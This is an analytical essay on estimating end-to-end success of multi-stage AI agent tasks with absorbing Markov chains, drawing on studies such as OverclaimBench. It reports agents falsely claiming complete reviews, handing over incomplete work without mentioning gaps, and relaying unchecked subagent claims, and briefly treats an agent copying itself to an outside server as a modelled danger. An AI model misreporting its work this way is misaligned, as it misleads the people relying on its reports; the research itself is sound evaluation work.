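In their OverclaimBench tests, Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models on five kinds of file review, such as a security audit, and checked whether the agent had seen at least one line of every file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, it hadn't. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, and in another 27.5% it handed over its review without mentioning the gap. Both count as mistaken completions in a chain, so 0.80 is a better estimate of *f* than 0.53.

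The models rank differently if failing to mention a gap counts as a false claim of completion. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed completeness in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 explicitly claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the rest. When silence is counted, Opus 5 has the lowest *f* of the twelve models, at 0.59, and GPT-5.6-luna has the highest, at 0.96.

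The team also tested the effect of making agents delegate parts of the review to other copies of the model. Six models covered all the files more often when they had to delegate, which raises *s*, but *f* didn't fall. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, and the share rose among the Claude models. Making an agent more capable therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at judging its own failures.

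These rates probably overstate how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the reviews mainly by testing Claude Opus. But their standard for a complete review was lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines. If the milestone were "has read every line", many of those runs would count as failures too.

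### Missed completions during longer work

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring recognition stage by stage. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, they told agents to end each message to the customer with one of four tags, indicating that the agent needed more information, was ready to act, had changed something but wasn't finished, or had completed the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state.

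After the task was complete, GPT-5.5 used the "completed" tag in 96 of 110 messages (87%) and Claude Sonnet 5 in 190 of 226 (84%). The rate was 64% for Claude Opus 5 and 48% (65 of 135) for GPT-6 Astra. These figures resemble *d*, but several messages can come from the same task, so they provide less information than the same number of independent messages would. GPT-6 Astra also put extra formatting around every reply, which this count ignores. Under the strict rules, the model would have scored zero at every stage.

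GPT-6 Astra's misses include all 18 messages after it had correctly handed the customer over to a human, and all 42 others where the customer hadn't yet said something like "thanks" or "it works". All 65 of its correct "completed" tags came from the remaining 75 messages. It seems to treat a task as complete only when the customer confirms it, although the researchers identified confirmations by keyword and can't show the cause. A careful support agent might reasonably wait for confirmation, but nobody would confirm anything in an unaided run, so an agent that waited would have a very low *d*.

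Earlier in the task, when GPT-6 Astra had changed something but not yet finished, it chose the correct tag in all 726 messages, so it never claimed completion too early at that point. GPT-5.5 was correct in only 11.5% of such messages. It usually named a stage it had already passed, but the reported error shares imply that it wrote "completed" too early in roughly 8% to 16% of these messages. Across four generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy in the middle of the task rose from 6% to 100%, but accuracy after completion fell from 89% to 48%, so a newer model doesn't necessarily have a higher *d*.

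The same study includes a scripted test that let the researchers change what the agent was told while the task stayed unfinished. When they removed a tool the agent needed and said another system would handle the remaining step, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The agents may have meant that their own part was done, which would be fairly sensible, but a chain still fails if no other system does the work. So *f* measured with every tool available may be too low for a stage in which the agent loses access to one.

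An agent that doesn't notice it has completed a task can also undo the work by continuing. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a desktop agent over three weeks of everyday computer use. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of them and partially completed 431. In 76 of the partial cases (17.6%), the researchers found a termination failure, meaning the agent stopped too early, repeated an action or continued without making progress. The rate for five models combined was 19.1%. These rates give neither *d* nor *f* because the category combines all of these errors.

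Low detection can be hard to see in success rates. In one of their examples, an agent asked to create a new sheet in Excel created it, failed to signal that it was done, and kept pressing the button until the workbook had several unwanted sheets. A grader who checks only for exactly one new sheet at the end records an ordinary failure, so the missed completion lowers *s* and never appears in *d*. An evaluator can catch such cases by recording whether the milestone held at any point during the trial, as well as whether it held at the end.

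### What AI developers track

AI developers have started to monitor false completion claims in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (safety reports published with a release) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for such claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

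An evaluator needs to know the denominator of a developer's false-claim rate before using it in a chained model. A rate over all tasks is (1 − *s*)*f*, which falls when the model succeeds more often, even if it misreports the same share of its failures. For example, a model that misreports 80% of its failures makes false claims on 8% of all tasks if it fails 10% of them, and on 4% if it fails 5%. Other denominators are even less useful. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes, but *f* can't be calculated from that share without knowing how many failures the agents reported honestly.

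OpenAI has also tried to reduce false claims by giving its o3 model impossible tasks during training and rewarding it for admitting that it had failed. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still explicitly claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. In 94% of incomplete runs, they either made that claim or didn't mention the gap.

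## Modelling one stage as an absorbing Markov chain

The probabilities *s*, *d* and *f* describe how a stage trial ends under one step budget and one rule about who checks the agent's claims. To predict what happens with twice the budget, or with someone correcting false claims, an evaluator needs to model the steps within a trial. One simple model is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between a fixed set of states until it enters one it can't leave. The probability of each move depends only on the current state. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* call the states it can't leave absorbing and the others transient. The definition also requires a route from every transient state to an absorbing one, so every run eventually ends.

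The chain below has six states. It isn't a published model, and its probabilities are illustrative rather than measured.

### States and transitions

A step is one action by the agent and the response it gets, such as a command and its output. The chain has two transient states. In "working", the milestone doesn't hold and the agent is still trying to reach it. In "reached but unnoticed", the milestone holds but the agent hasn't yet treated the stage as complete. The four absorbing states are the four outcomes of a stage trial.

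If the stage is to get a database server running, one step can have these results:

| From | What happens | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The server starts and the agent notices at once | Recognised success | $ah = 0.02$ |
| Working | The server starts and the agent doesn't notice | Reached but unnoticed | $a(1-h) = 0.02$ |
| Working | The agent wrongly concludes that the server is running | Mistaken completion | $b = 0.02$ |
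| Working | The agent gives up | Plain failure | $c = 0.02$ |
| Working | None of these | Working | $1-a-b-c = 0.92$ |
| Reached but unnoticed | The agent notices | Recognised success | $r = 0.15$ |
| Reached but unnoticed | The agent removes or breaks the server | Working | $u = 0.05$ |
| Reached but unnoticed | The run ends | Undetected success | $e = 0.05$ |
| Reached but unnoticed | None of these | Reached but unnoticed | $1-r-u-e = 0.75$ |

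Here *a* = 0.04 is the chance per step of reaching the milestone, and *h* = 0.5 is the chance of noticing it in the same step. As in the outcome table, noticing means acting on the success, so an agent that keeps testing a healthy server is still in the "reached but unnoticed" state.

### Computing the four outcomes

The transition probabilities between transient states form a matrix *Q*, and those from transient states to absorbing states form a matrix *R*. In both matrices, the first row is for "working" and the second is for "reached but unnoticed". The columns of *R* are recognised success, undetected success, mistaken completion and plain failure.

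$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.92 & 0.02\\ 0.05 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.02 & 0 & 0.02 & 0.02\\ 0.15 & 0.05 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $Q^k$ are the chances of being in each transient state after *k* steps. Adding them up over all *k* gives the expected number of steps the agent spends in each state. The sum is called the fundamental matrix:

$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

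*I* is the identity matrix. The second equality holds because $(I-Q)(I+Q+\cdots+Q^k) = I-Q^{k+1}$, and $Q^{k+1}$ shrinks to zero as the remaining runs end.

A two-by-two matrix is easy to invert by hand. Swap the diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, which here is 0.08 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.019:

$$I-Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.08 & -0.02\\ -0.05 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}\qquad N=\frac{1}{0.019}\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.02\\ 0.05 & 0.08\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}13.16 & 1.05\\ 2.63 & 4.21\end{pmatrix}$$

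The first row applies to an agent that starts in "working". On average it spends 13.16 steps there and 1.05 steps with an unnoticed success, so a trial lasts about 14.2 steps. The second row applies to an agent that starts with an unnoticed success. An evaluator could set this up by starting the server before the trial and not telling the agent.

Multiplying the expected steps in each state by the chance per step of each ending gives the outcome probabilities, which are the entries of *NR*. For an agent that starts in "working", they are:

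- Recognised success: 13.16 × 0.02 + 1.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.421
- Undetected success: 1.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.053
- Mistaken completion: 13.16 × 0.02 ≈ 0.263
- Plain failure: 13.16 × 0.02 ≈ 0.263

Therefore, *s* = 0.474, *d* = 0.889 and *f* = 0.5. The agent reaches the milestone at some point in half of all trials, because $a/(a+b+c)$ = 0.04/0.08. It declares success in 68.4% of all trials.

Following the paths gives the same answer without matrices. When the agent leaves "working", it goes to each of four states with probability 0.25. From "reached but unnoticed", it goes to recognised success with probability 0.6 and back to "working" with probability 0.2. The chance of recognised success without returning to "working" is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.40. The chance of returning to "working" is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the same probabilities apply after each return, so the total chance of recognised success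 is 0.40 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + …) = 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.421.

The path calculation does not use the probabilities of staying in the same state, 0.92 and 0.75. Without a step limit, the outcome probabilities depend only on *h* and the ratios *a* : *b* : *c* and *r* : *u* : *e*. An agent that did everything ten times more slowly would therefore have the same proportion of trials end in each outcome.

The fundamental matrix also shows which per-step probabilities matter most. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing chains to records of LLM agents, gives a first-order rule for changes to *Q*: the change in the probability of success is roughly the expected number of steps in the affected state, times the change in the per-step probability, times the chance of success from the state the agent now goes to. If *b* falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the agent keeps working in those cases, the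 rule predicts a gain of 13.16 × 0.01 × 0.421 ≈ 0.055. The exact gain is 0.064. Raising *r* by 0.01 adds only 0.003, because the agent spends few steps in "reached but unnoticed" and most agents there succeed anyway.

### Changing who checks

The matrices above describe an unaided run. In a checked run, a false claim no longer ends the stage, so the 0.02 for mistaken completion moves from *R* to the probability of staying in "working", which rises from 0.92 to 0.94. The determinant falls to 0.06 × 0.25 − 0.001 = 0.014, so the agent spends 17.9 steps working instead of 13.2. Recognised success rises from 0.421 to 0.571. Undetected success also rises, from 0.053 to 0.071, because an agent that keeps working has more chances to reach the milestone and overlook it.

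In an announced run, the evaluator also tells the agent as soon as it reaches the milestone, so *h* = 1. The entry for recognised success in the first row of *R* becomes 0.04. The *Q* entry for moving from "working" to "reached but unnoticed" becomes zero, so the agent can no longer undo or abandon a success it hasn't noticed. The probability of recognised success is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02) ≈ 0.667, and in the remaining third of trials the agent gives up.

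If the evaluator announces success but a false claim ends the trial, the rate is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. A stage trial that stops at the milestone or the first false claim, whichever comes first, measures this rate. The same agent in the same environment can therefore have a "success rate" from 0.421 to 0.667, depending on who judges the stage and when the trial stops.

These figures assume a perfect checker. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a loop in which an agent retries until an imperfect checker accepts its result. The chance that the accepted result is wrong equals the chance that an attempt gives a wrong result and the checker accepts it, divided by the chance that the checker accepts an attempt's result at all. For example, if 40% of attempts give a correct result that is accepted and 10% give a wrong result that is accepted, a fifth of the accepted results are wrong.

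If the checker in the server example accepts one false claim in four, the probability of mistaken completion per step is 0.005, and recognised success is 0.525 instead of 0.571. An agent without a checker would get the same result if it discovered three quarters of its own false claims and returned to the same working state to fix them.

A checker can also reject true claims, which sends the agent from recognised success back to "reached but unnoticed". If this happens to one true claim in ten and the checker catches every false one, the probability of recognised success falls from 0.571 to 0.554. The loss is small because the agent can usually claim success again.

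It would be larger if wrong rejections made agents damage finished work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a check after each step with four rates: how often the check flags a real error, how often the agent then fixes it, how often the check flags correct work, and how often the agent then breaks that work. Checking helps only if it leads to more fixes than breakages. For an agent that gets 90% of steps right, this means the product of the first two rates must be more than nine times the product of the last two. The required ratio rises with the agent's accuracy, so a checker that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one.

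### Limiting the number of steps

A real trial has a step budget, so the evaluator needs the probabilities after *n* steps rather than in the limit. The chance of reaching an ending on step *t* + 1 is $Q^tR$. Adding this up from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1 gives

$$(I + Q + \cdots + Q^{n-1})R = (I-Q^n)NR$$

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same formula for the chance that an agent succeeds within a given number of steps. With more than one kind of success and failure, the evaluator also has to classify trials that are still running when the budget ends. Their probabilities are in the first row of $Q^n$. A trial stopped in "working" is a plain failure, and one stopped in "reached but unnoticed" is an undetected success. With a budget of ten steps, 44.9% of all trials stop in "working" and 4.5% in "reached but unnoticed".

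| Step budget | Recognised success | Undetected success | Mistaken completion | Plain failure | *s* | *d* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.143 | 0.592 | 0.266 | 0.757 | 0.194 |
| 30 | 0.373 | 0.056 | 0.237 | 0.333 | 0.430 | 0.869 | 0.416 |
| 50 | 0.411 | 0.053 | 0.258 | 0.278 | 0.464 | 0.885 | 0.481 |
| No limit | 0.421 | 0.053 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.474 | 0.889 | 0.500 |

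The agent's behaviour per step is the same in every row, but all three summary probabilities rise with the budget. *f* rises the most proportionally, because a short budget stops many failing agents before they can make a false claim. An evaluator who measured *f* in ten-step trials would badly underestimate it for longer runs.

Under a step budget, rejected claims also lower the chance of recognised success because each one uses a step. With 30 steps, recognised success is 0.456 in a checked run and 0.562 in an announced one, compared with 0.571 and 0.667 without a limit.

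The table assumes that the agent can reach the milestone from its first step, which is often unrealistic. If it had to spend exactly 20 steps reading documentation first, a 30-step budget would leave ten working steps, and recognised success would be 0.201 instead of 0.373. An evaluator can represent this by adding transient states before "working". Without a step limit, these extra states would not change the results, as long as the agent never gives up or claims success while in them.

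### What coding agents do after reaching a correct solution

Experiments on coding agents provide direct evidence about the "reached but unnoticed" case. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) gave five models real software issues from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. They saved the agent's code changes after every step and later ran the official tests on each distinct version. The agents never saw these tests, so the measurement didn't affect their behaviour.

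In 82% of the Qwen3-Coder runs that reached a correct version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the first edit to the source code was already correct. That edit came at a median of step 30, so the chance of reaching the milestone was zero for much of the run and then jumped, which is very different from a constant *a*.

The agents then took a long time to stop. In solved runs on Verified, the median number of steps after the first correct version was 6 for GPT-6 Luna, 10 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 16 for Qwen3-Coder and 57 for Laguna-XS.2. In most of these steps, the agents ran tests or other checks. The extra checking was partly sensible, since the agents couldn't see the official tests and had to judge the fix from their own evidence.

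An agent can be slow to notice its success and still have a high *d*. Only 1% to 4% of the solved runs in each setting ended at a step or context limit. If the agents submitted their work in all the others, *d* was at least 0.96, because *r* was small but *e* was much smaller. A tighter budget could lower *d*. Half of Laguna-XS.2's solved runs on Verified lasted 95 steps or more, although the median first correct version came at step 38. A limit of 60 steps would probably have left many of the recognised successes undetected.

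Cim and colleagues also found that, depending on the model and benchmark, 61% to 96% of the runs that reached a correct version kept it to the end, 3% to 31% broke it and repaired it, and 1% to 8% broke it and ended unsolved. The illustrative chain falls within all three ranges, at about 90%, 5% and 5%.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, give a much higher figure for a broader category. They studied 914 failed runs in which coding agents had edited the right functions but produced an incorrect fix, and concluded that in 39.7% of them the agent had reached correct code and then overwritten it or kept changing it. However, most of these runs were counted because the agent made at least three edits to the right file and none survived, which doesn't show that any of the edits was correct. The clearest evidence is five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the reference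 solution and later destroyed it. All five passed the official tests when the researchers restored the earlier version. Cim and colleagues tested every version, so their figures are a better guide to *u*.

Their results also show a weakness in the chain, which returns an agent that undoes a success to the same "working" state it started in, with the same chance of finishing as before. In each of the four settings that Cim and colleagues studied most closely, the repair rate among runs that broke a correct version (roughly 56% to 79%) was higher than the solve rate across all tasks (22% to 56%). Tasks on which an agent reaches a correct version tend to be easier, and an agent that has already written the fix may find it easier to write again. An evaluator who sees this pattern can add a separate "working again" state with a higher *a*.

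### When *s*, *d* and *f* are enough

If the budget, the checking rule and the environment stay fixed, the evaluator needs only the three summary probabilities, *s*, *d* and *f*, to describe how the stage ends. Many combinations of the chain's seven per-step probabilities give the same *s*, *d* and *f*, so the per-step probabilities are worth measuring only if they change a prediction.

Adding a checker doesn't always require the chain. Without a step limit, an agent whose false claim is rejected effectively starts the trial again, so the evaluator can remove mistaken completions and rescale the other outcomes:

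$$P(\text{recognised success, checked}) = \frac{sd}{1-(1-s)f} = \frac{0.421}{0.737} \approx 0.571$$

This shortcut fails when the agent has a step budget, because an agent that makes a false claim halfway through has only half its steps left. Applied to the 30-step results, the shortcut gives 0.490, while the chain gives 0.456. The shortcut would also fail if the agent learned something useful from a rejection, or if the false claim had led it to leave the work in a worse state.

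Undoing matters most for predicting an announced run. A second agent, with *a* = 0.036, *h* = 0.5, *b* = *c* = 0.02, *r* = 0.175, *u* = 0 and *e* = 0.05, never undoes a success. It has the same *s*, *d* and *f* as the first agent, and the same 57.1% success rate in a checked run. But in an announced run it succeeds 64.3% of the time, against 66.7% for the first agent. The first agent gains more from an immediate announcement because it sometimes reaches the milestone and then destroys it. Data on final outcomes alone would not show this difference, but checks of the milestone during the trial could.

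### Earlier chains for software and agents

The fundamental matrix comes from *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976), a reprint of a 1960 textbook. Kemeny and Snell preferred it to the eigenvalue methods common at the time because its entries can be read directly as probabilities and expected counts. It was also easy to program, and they wrote software for the IBM 704 to calculate it.

In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) applied absorbing chains to computer programs. He had observed that a program with known errors can still be reliable for users who rarely need the faulty parts. His transient states are therefore the program's components, and the transitions reflect how control passes between them for a particular group of users.

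*How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?* (Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur, 2000) explains how Cheung added failure to a Markov chain of software components. If a component works with probability 0.99, he multiplies each of its outgoing transition probabilities by 0.99 and adds a transition with probability 0.01 to an absorbing failure state. A second absorbing state represents correct output, and he uses the fundamental matrix to calculate the probability of ending there. When the components run once each in a fixed order, that probability is the product of their reliabilities, just as the milestone method multiplies stage success rates.

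Cheung's model has only two endings, so it can't distinguish detected failures from undetected ones. Arlat, Kanoun and Laprie made that distinction in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1990). One design they analysed runs a program and then an acceptance test on its result. If the test rejects the result, a second, independently written program takes over. If the test rejects that result too, the system delivers nothing, which they call a benign failure. If the test accepts a wrong result, they call the failure catastrophic.

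A benign failure corresponds to a plain failure in the stage chain, and a catastrophic failure corresponds to a mistaken completion. The 1990 model includes the case where the test rejects a good result from the first program and then accepts a good one from the second. But it has no separate ending for a good result that the system never recognises. If the test wrongly rejects both programs' results, the system delivers nothing, which counts as a benign failure.

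The 1990 model also allows for a single flaw that affects both the program and its test and leads directly to catastrophic failure. An agent that judges its own work faces a similar risk, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also make the agent's check pass.

In both models, which endings are absorbing depends on the question. Arlat and his colleagues treat both benign and catastrophic failures as final when measuring reliability, but only catastrophic ones when measuring safety, because the system can resume after a benign failure with different input. A checked run does the reverse, since the agent can recover from a false claim but not from giving up.

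Recent Markov chains for language models mostly return to having fewer absorbing states. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a language model that repeatedly revises its output for a formal verifier, with "Verified" as the final absorbing state. If that is the only absorbing state, the chain is certain to reach it eventually, so the useful quantity is how long this takes.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* models two endings, success and fatal failure. Its success probability could be either *s* or *sd*, depending on whether the person labelling the runs requires the agent to recognise that it succeeded. The paper tests its method on synthetic runs generated by known Markov chains. On seven sets of these, the predicted chance of success within a given number of steps differed by at most 5.3 percentage points from the rate in runs held back from fitting. This shows that the method can recover a Markov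 chain when one exists, but the paper leaves open whether real agents behave like one.

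## Joining the stages into an end-to-end probability

Each way a stage can end leaves the next stage in a different position. The table shows this for an agent that must get a database server running and then create its users. The probabilities come from the stage example, for an unaided run without a step limit.

| Outcome of the stage | Probability | What the next stage gets |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised success | 0.421 | A correct start: the server runs and the agent creates the users |
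| Undetected success | 0.053 | Nothing: the server runs, but the agent keeps working on it until the run ends |
| Mistaken completion | 0.263 | A false start: the agent tries to create users on a server that isn't running |
| Plain failure | 0.263 | Nothing: the run ends |

The end-to-end formulas and the numbers calculated from this example are constructions for illustration, not published results.

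### The strict case

In the strict case, every milestone is necessary, the agent never repairs a false start, and it begins a stage only after treating the previous one as complete. A false start then always ends in failure, because a necessary milestone stays missing. An undetected success fails too, because the agent never gets to the next stage. The agent can finish knowingly only by recognising a success in every stage. If $C_i$ is a recognised success in stage *i*, then

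$$P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\cdots P(C_n\mid C_1,\dots,C_{n-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i d_i$$

Each $s_i$ and $d_i$ must be the rate for an agent that reached stage *i* correctly through its own work, so using rates measured from prepared states again relies on the transport assumption. Five stages like the one in the example give an end-to-end probability of 0.421⁵ ≈ 0.0132, or about one run in 76.

The false-completion probability *f* doesn't appear in this formula because false starts and plain failures both end in failure here. If some false starts can be rescued, the split between the two affects the result, and the formula has to include *f*.

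### The last stage

Recognising a success matters in the first four stages because the agent has to move on. After the last stage there is nothing to move on to. If the evaluator judges the task by the state of the world, the last stage therefore contributes $s_n$ alone:

$$P(\text{final state correct}) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} s_i d_i\right) s_n$$

In the example this is 0.421⁴ × 0.474 ≈ 0.0149. It is higher than the strict value by a factor of 1/*d*, which is only 1.125 here. For an agent with a detection probability of 0.44, like InternVL3.5-38B in the simulated houses, the factor would be 2.3.

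The right version depends on the danger. If an agent copies itself to an outside server, the copy exists whether or not the agent knows the transfer worked. If the agent has to report a result or stop at the right moment, it also has to recognise that it has succeeded. Some harms happen as soon as the agent first reaches the milestone, as when it sends a payment. For these, the last factor should be the probability of ever reaching the milestone, which is 0.5 in the example and gives a total of 0.0157.

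### Repairs and harmless gaps

An agent that has wrongly moved on may later discover its mistake and go back. Let *g* be the chance that it discovers a mistaken completion and restarts the stage as if nothing had happened. If *x* is the chance that the stage eventually ends in a recognised success, then

$$x = sd + (1-s)f\,g\,x \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{sd}{1-(1-s)f\,g}$$

With *g* = 0.5, the factor for each stage rises from 0.421 to 0.421/(1 − 0.263 × 0.5) ≈ 0.485. The end-to-end probability over five stages is then 0.027, about twice the strict value. With *g* = 1, the factor is 0.571, the same as in a checked run.

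A false completion can also be harmless, which means the milestone wasn't strictly necessary. For example, the script that creates the users might start the server itself, so the earlier crash doesn't matter. If *k* is the chance that the later stages work despite the missed milestone, the factor is *sd* + (1 − *s*)*fk*. With *k* = 0.1, the factor is 0.447 and the total is 0.018.

If some mistaken completions are repaired and others are harmless, the two formulas combine, as long as *g* and *k* add up to no more than one:

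$$x = \frac{sd + (1-s)f\,k}{1-(1-s)f\,g}$$

| Assumption | Factor per stage | Same factor in all five stages | Strict factor in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.421 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Repair, *g* = 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| Harmless gap, *k* = 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Both | 0.515 | 0.036 | 0.030 |

The last column is usually the better one, because no later stage can expose or work around a mistake in the final stage. Mistakes in earlier stages often show up later, as when the attempt to create users fails. The third column fits only if the agent reviews its work at the end, or if the final goal is looser than the last milestone.

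### Moving on without recognising success

An agent sometimes reaches the next stage without recognising that it has completed the previous one. For example, the surrounding software might allow 30 steps for each stage and then issue the next instruction regardless. Let *m* be the probability that an undetected success still leads to the next stage. The factor becomes *sd* + *ms*(1 − *d*), which is again 0.447 for *m* = 0.5.

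With *m* = 1 the factor is *s*, and the total is 0.474⁵ ≈ 0.024. The ordinary product of success rates is therefore correct for an agent that always moves on from a finished stage, whether or not it detects that the stage is finished. But an agent that follows a fixed schedule also moves on from unfinished stages, which turns plain failures into false starts.

An evaluator should not count the same behaviour twice. If an agent in a stage trial doubts its success but still tries to create the users, this already counts as a recognised success under the classification rules. The probability *m* covers only moves that would have come after the trial ended.

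### Shared budgets and repeated attempts

The strict product gives each stage its own step limit, as in the stage trials, but a full run usually has one limit for all stages. In the example, a limit of 30 steps per stage gives an end-to-end probability of 0.373⁵ ≈ 0.007. If the five stages instead share 150 steps, the probability is about 0.013, almost as high as with no limit, because slow stages can use the steps that quick ones leave over.

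The strict case also treats a plain failure as final, although someone may let the agent try again. How much this helps depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse two extremes for a chain of milestones. Suppose the agent has four milestones to pass and ten attempts, each at a single milestone. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which can start at any of seven positions in the sequence. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, its four successes can fall in 210 different combinations of attempts. The bound on the chance of finishing is therefore 7 times the product of the four success probabilities in the first case and 210 times that product in the second.

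Their chain has no false starts or missed completions, so the agent always works on the first milestone it still lacks. A real agent benefits from the progress it has kept only if it recognizes that progress. For example, an agent that doubts whether a healthy server is working may reinstall it and have to start over.

### Why a false start isn't a fresh attempt

The repair formula assumes that discovering a mistake returns the agent to where it was when the stage began, but the agent may have built a lot on the mistake before discovering it. Suppose the agent mistakenly treats stage 1 as complete. If it finds out at the start of stage 2, it needs one recognised success to get back to that point, with probability 0.421. If it finds out at the start of stage 5 and has to redo everything, it needs four, with probability 0.421⁴ ≈ 0.031. If some of the later work can be saved, the probability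 lies between these two figures.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case of an error discovered late. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command for entering the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first visible error came at step 23, when the agent tried to record its changes and couldn't because the folder was not a repository.

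The team annotated 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks, including this one. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. For half of these errors, at most one step remained before the point after which the annotators saw no successful correction. That point is known only in hindsight, so a better agent might still have recovered later. The runs also used models from 2025.

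In the same study, 71% of the 610 successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12. Successful and failed runs differed mostly in how the agents reacted to errors. About three quarters of each group contained a visible error signal, but the agent responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. A single *g* for all mistakes therefore averages over errors that an agent fixes almost immediately and errors that it never fixes.

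An agent may also discover a mistake and fail to repair it. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents take over desktop tasks from the middle of their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. The agents saw the earlier history but got no warning that anything was wrong. They recognised a problem in the earlier work in 8% to 44% of cases, depending on the agent and the takeover point. Averaged across agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent recognised a problem succeeded, against 12.2% of the others.

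The states came only from tasks that the agent had already failed, so these rates are lower than they would be for an average task. The judge also looked for recognition only in the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, so it would have missed later discoveries. But the small gap between the two groups is a reason not to use a detection rate as *g*. Agents often named the problem and then left the affected files or records unchanged. For these agents, *g* = 0.5 with a full second chance would be far too generous.

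GPT 5.5 had the best result for completing a task from an inherited error, at 25.5%. Hu and colleagues define this measure as success in at least one of three runs, but one agent passed more than 30% of its single runs, which is impossible under that definition if the best result was 25.5%. The single-run rates are therefore safer to use.

Going back can work very well when it removes the error. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took desktop tasks that the model EvoCUA-32B had failed and returned it either to the beginning or to a later point in its run, such as the step just before the error. For the same number of retries, the later starting points produced more successes than a full restart, especially when the agent had only a few tries. A clean return can work better than a fresh attempt because the agent keeps its earlier correct work.

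Agents rarely return to an earlier state by themselves. When EvoCUA-32B simply continued from an erroneous state, it restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to restore a given state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. An imperfect return can do harm because the agent may act as if it were back in the earlier state. In one case, an agent kept scrolling for a font in a menu that was no longer open.

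### The clean, contaminated and failed model

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November, represent carried-over errors with three states. A run is clean while it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated while it carries one, and failed once the damage is irreversible. The table gives the chance of each move in a single step:

| State before the step | Clean afterwards | Contaminated afterwards | Failed afterwards |
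|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − *q* | *q* | 0 |
| Contaminated | *r* | 1 − *r* − *b* | *b* |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here *q* is the chance of introducing an error, *r* the chance of recovering from it, and *b* the chance that the error becomes a failure. This *r* and *b* differ from those in the stage chain. The paper uses illustrative values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05. The chance that a run hasn't failed after 100 steps is then 0.11 without recovery and 0.64 with *r* = 0.25.

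The effect is large because a contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*). This probability is 1 without recovery and 1/6 with *r* = 0.25, so six times as many errors occur before one is fatal. Without recovery, the average run lasts 53 steps before failing; with recovery, it lasts 220.

A run that hasn't failed isn't necessarily in good shape, since an agent still building on a crashed server counts as surviving. The chance of being clean after 100 steps is closer to success in a staged task. It rises from 0.05 to 0.58. The model has no finishing state and no missed completions, so it can't replace the stage formulas, but the same idea works from stage to stage:

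$$T=\begin{pmatrix} sd & (1-s)f\\ v & w\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row describes a run that enters a stage clean, and the second describes one that enters with a false start. In the second row, *v* is the chance that the agent repairs the gap and also completes the current stage, and *w* is the chance that it moves on with the gap still there. Each row adds up to less than one because the remaining runs end. After *n* stages, the chance of a clean finish is the top-left entry of $T^n$. If *v* = 0, this entry equals the strict product for any *w*.

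With *v* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, five stages give an end-to-end probability of 0.029. This assumes that old errors are as easy to repair as new ones. If the agent can repair an error only in the stage right after it occurs, the probability falls to 0.022. An evaluator who suspects that errors become harder to fix with age can add a separate state for older errors.

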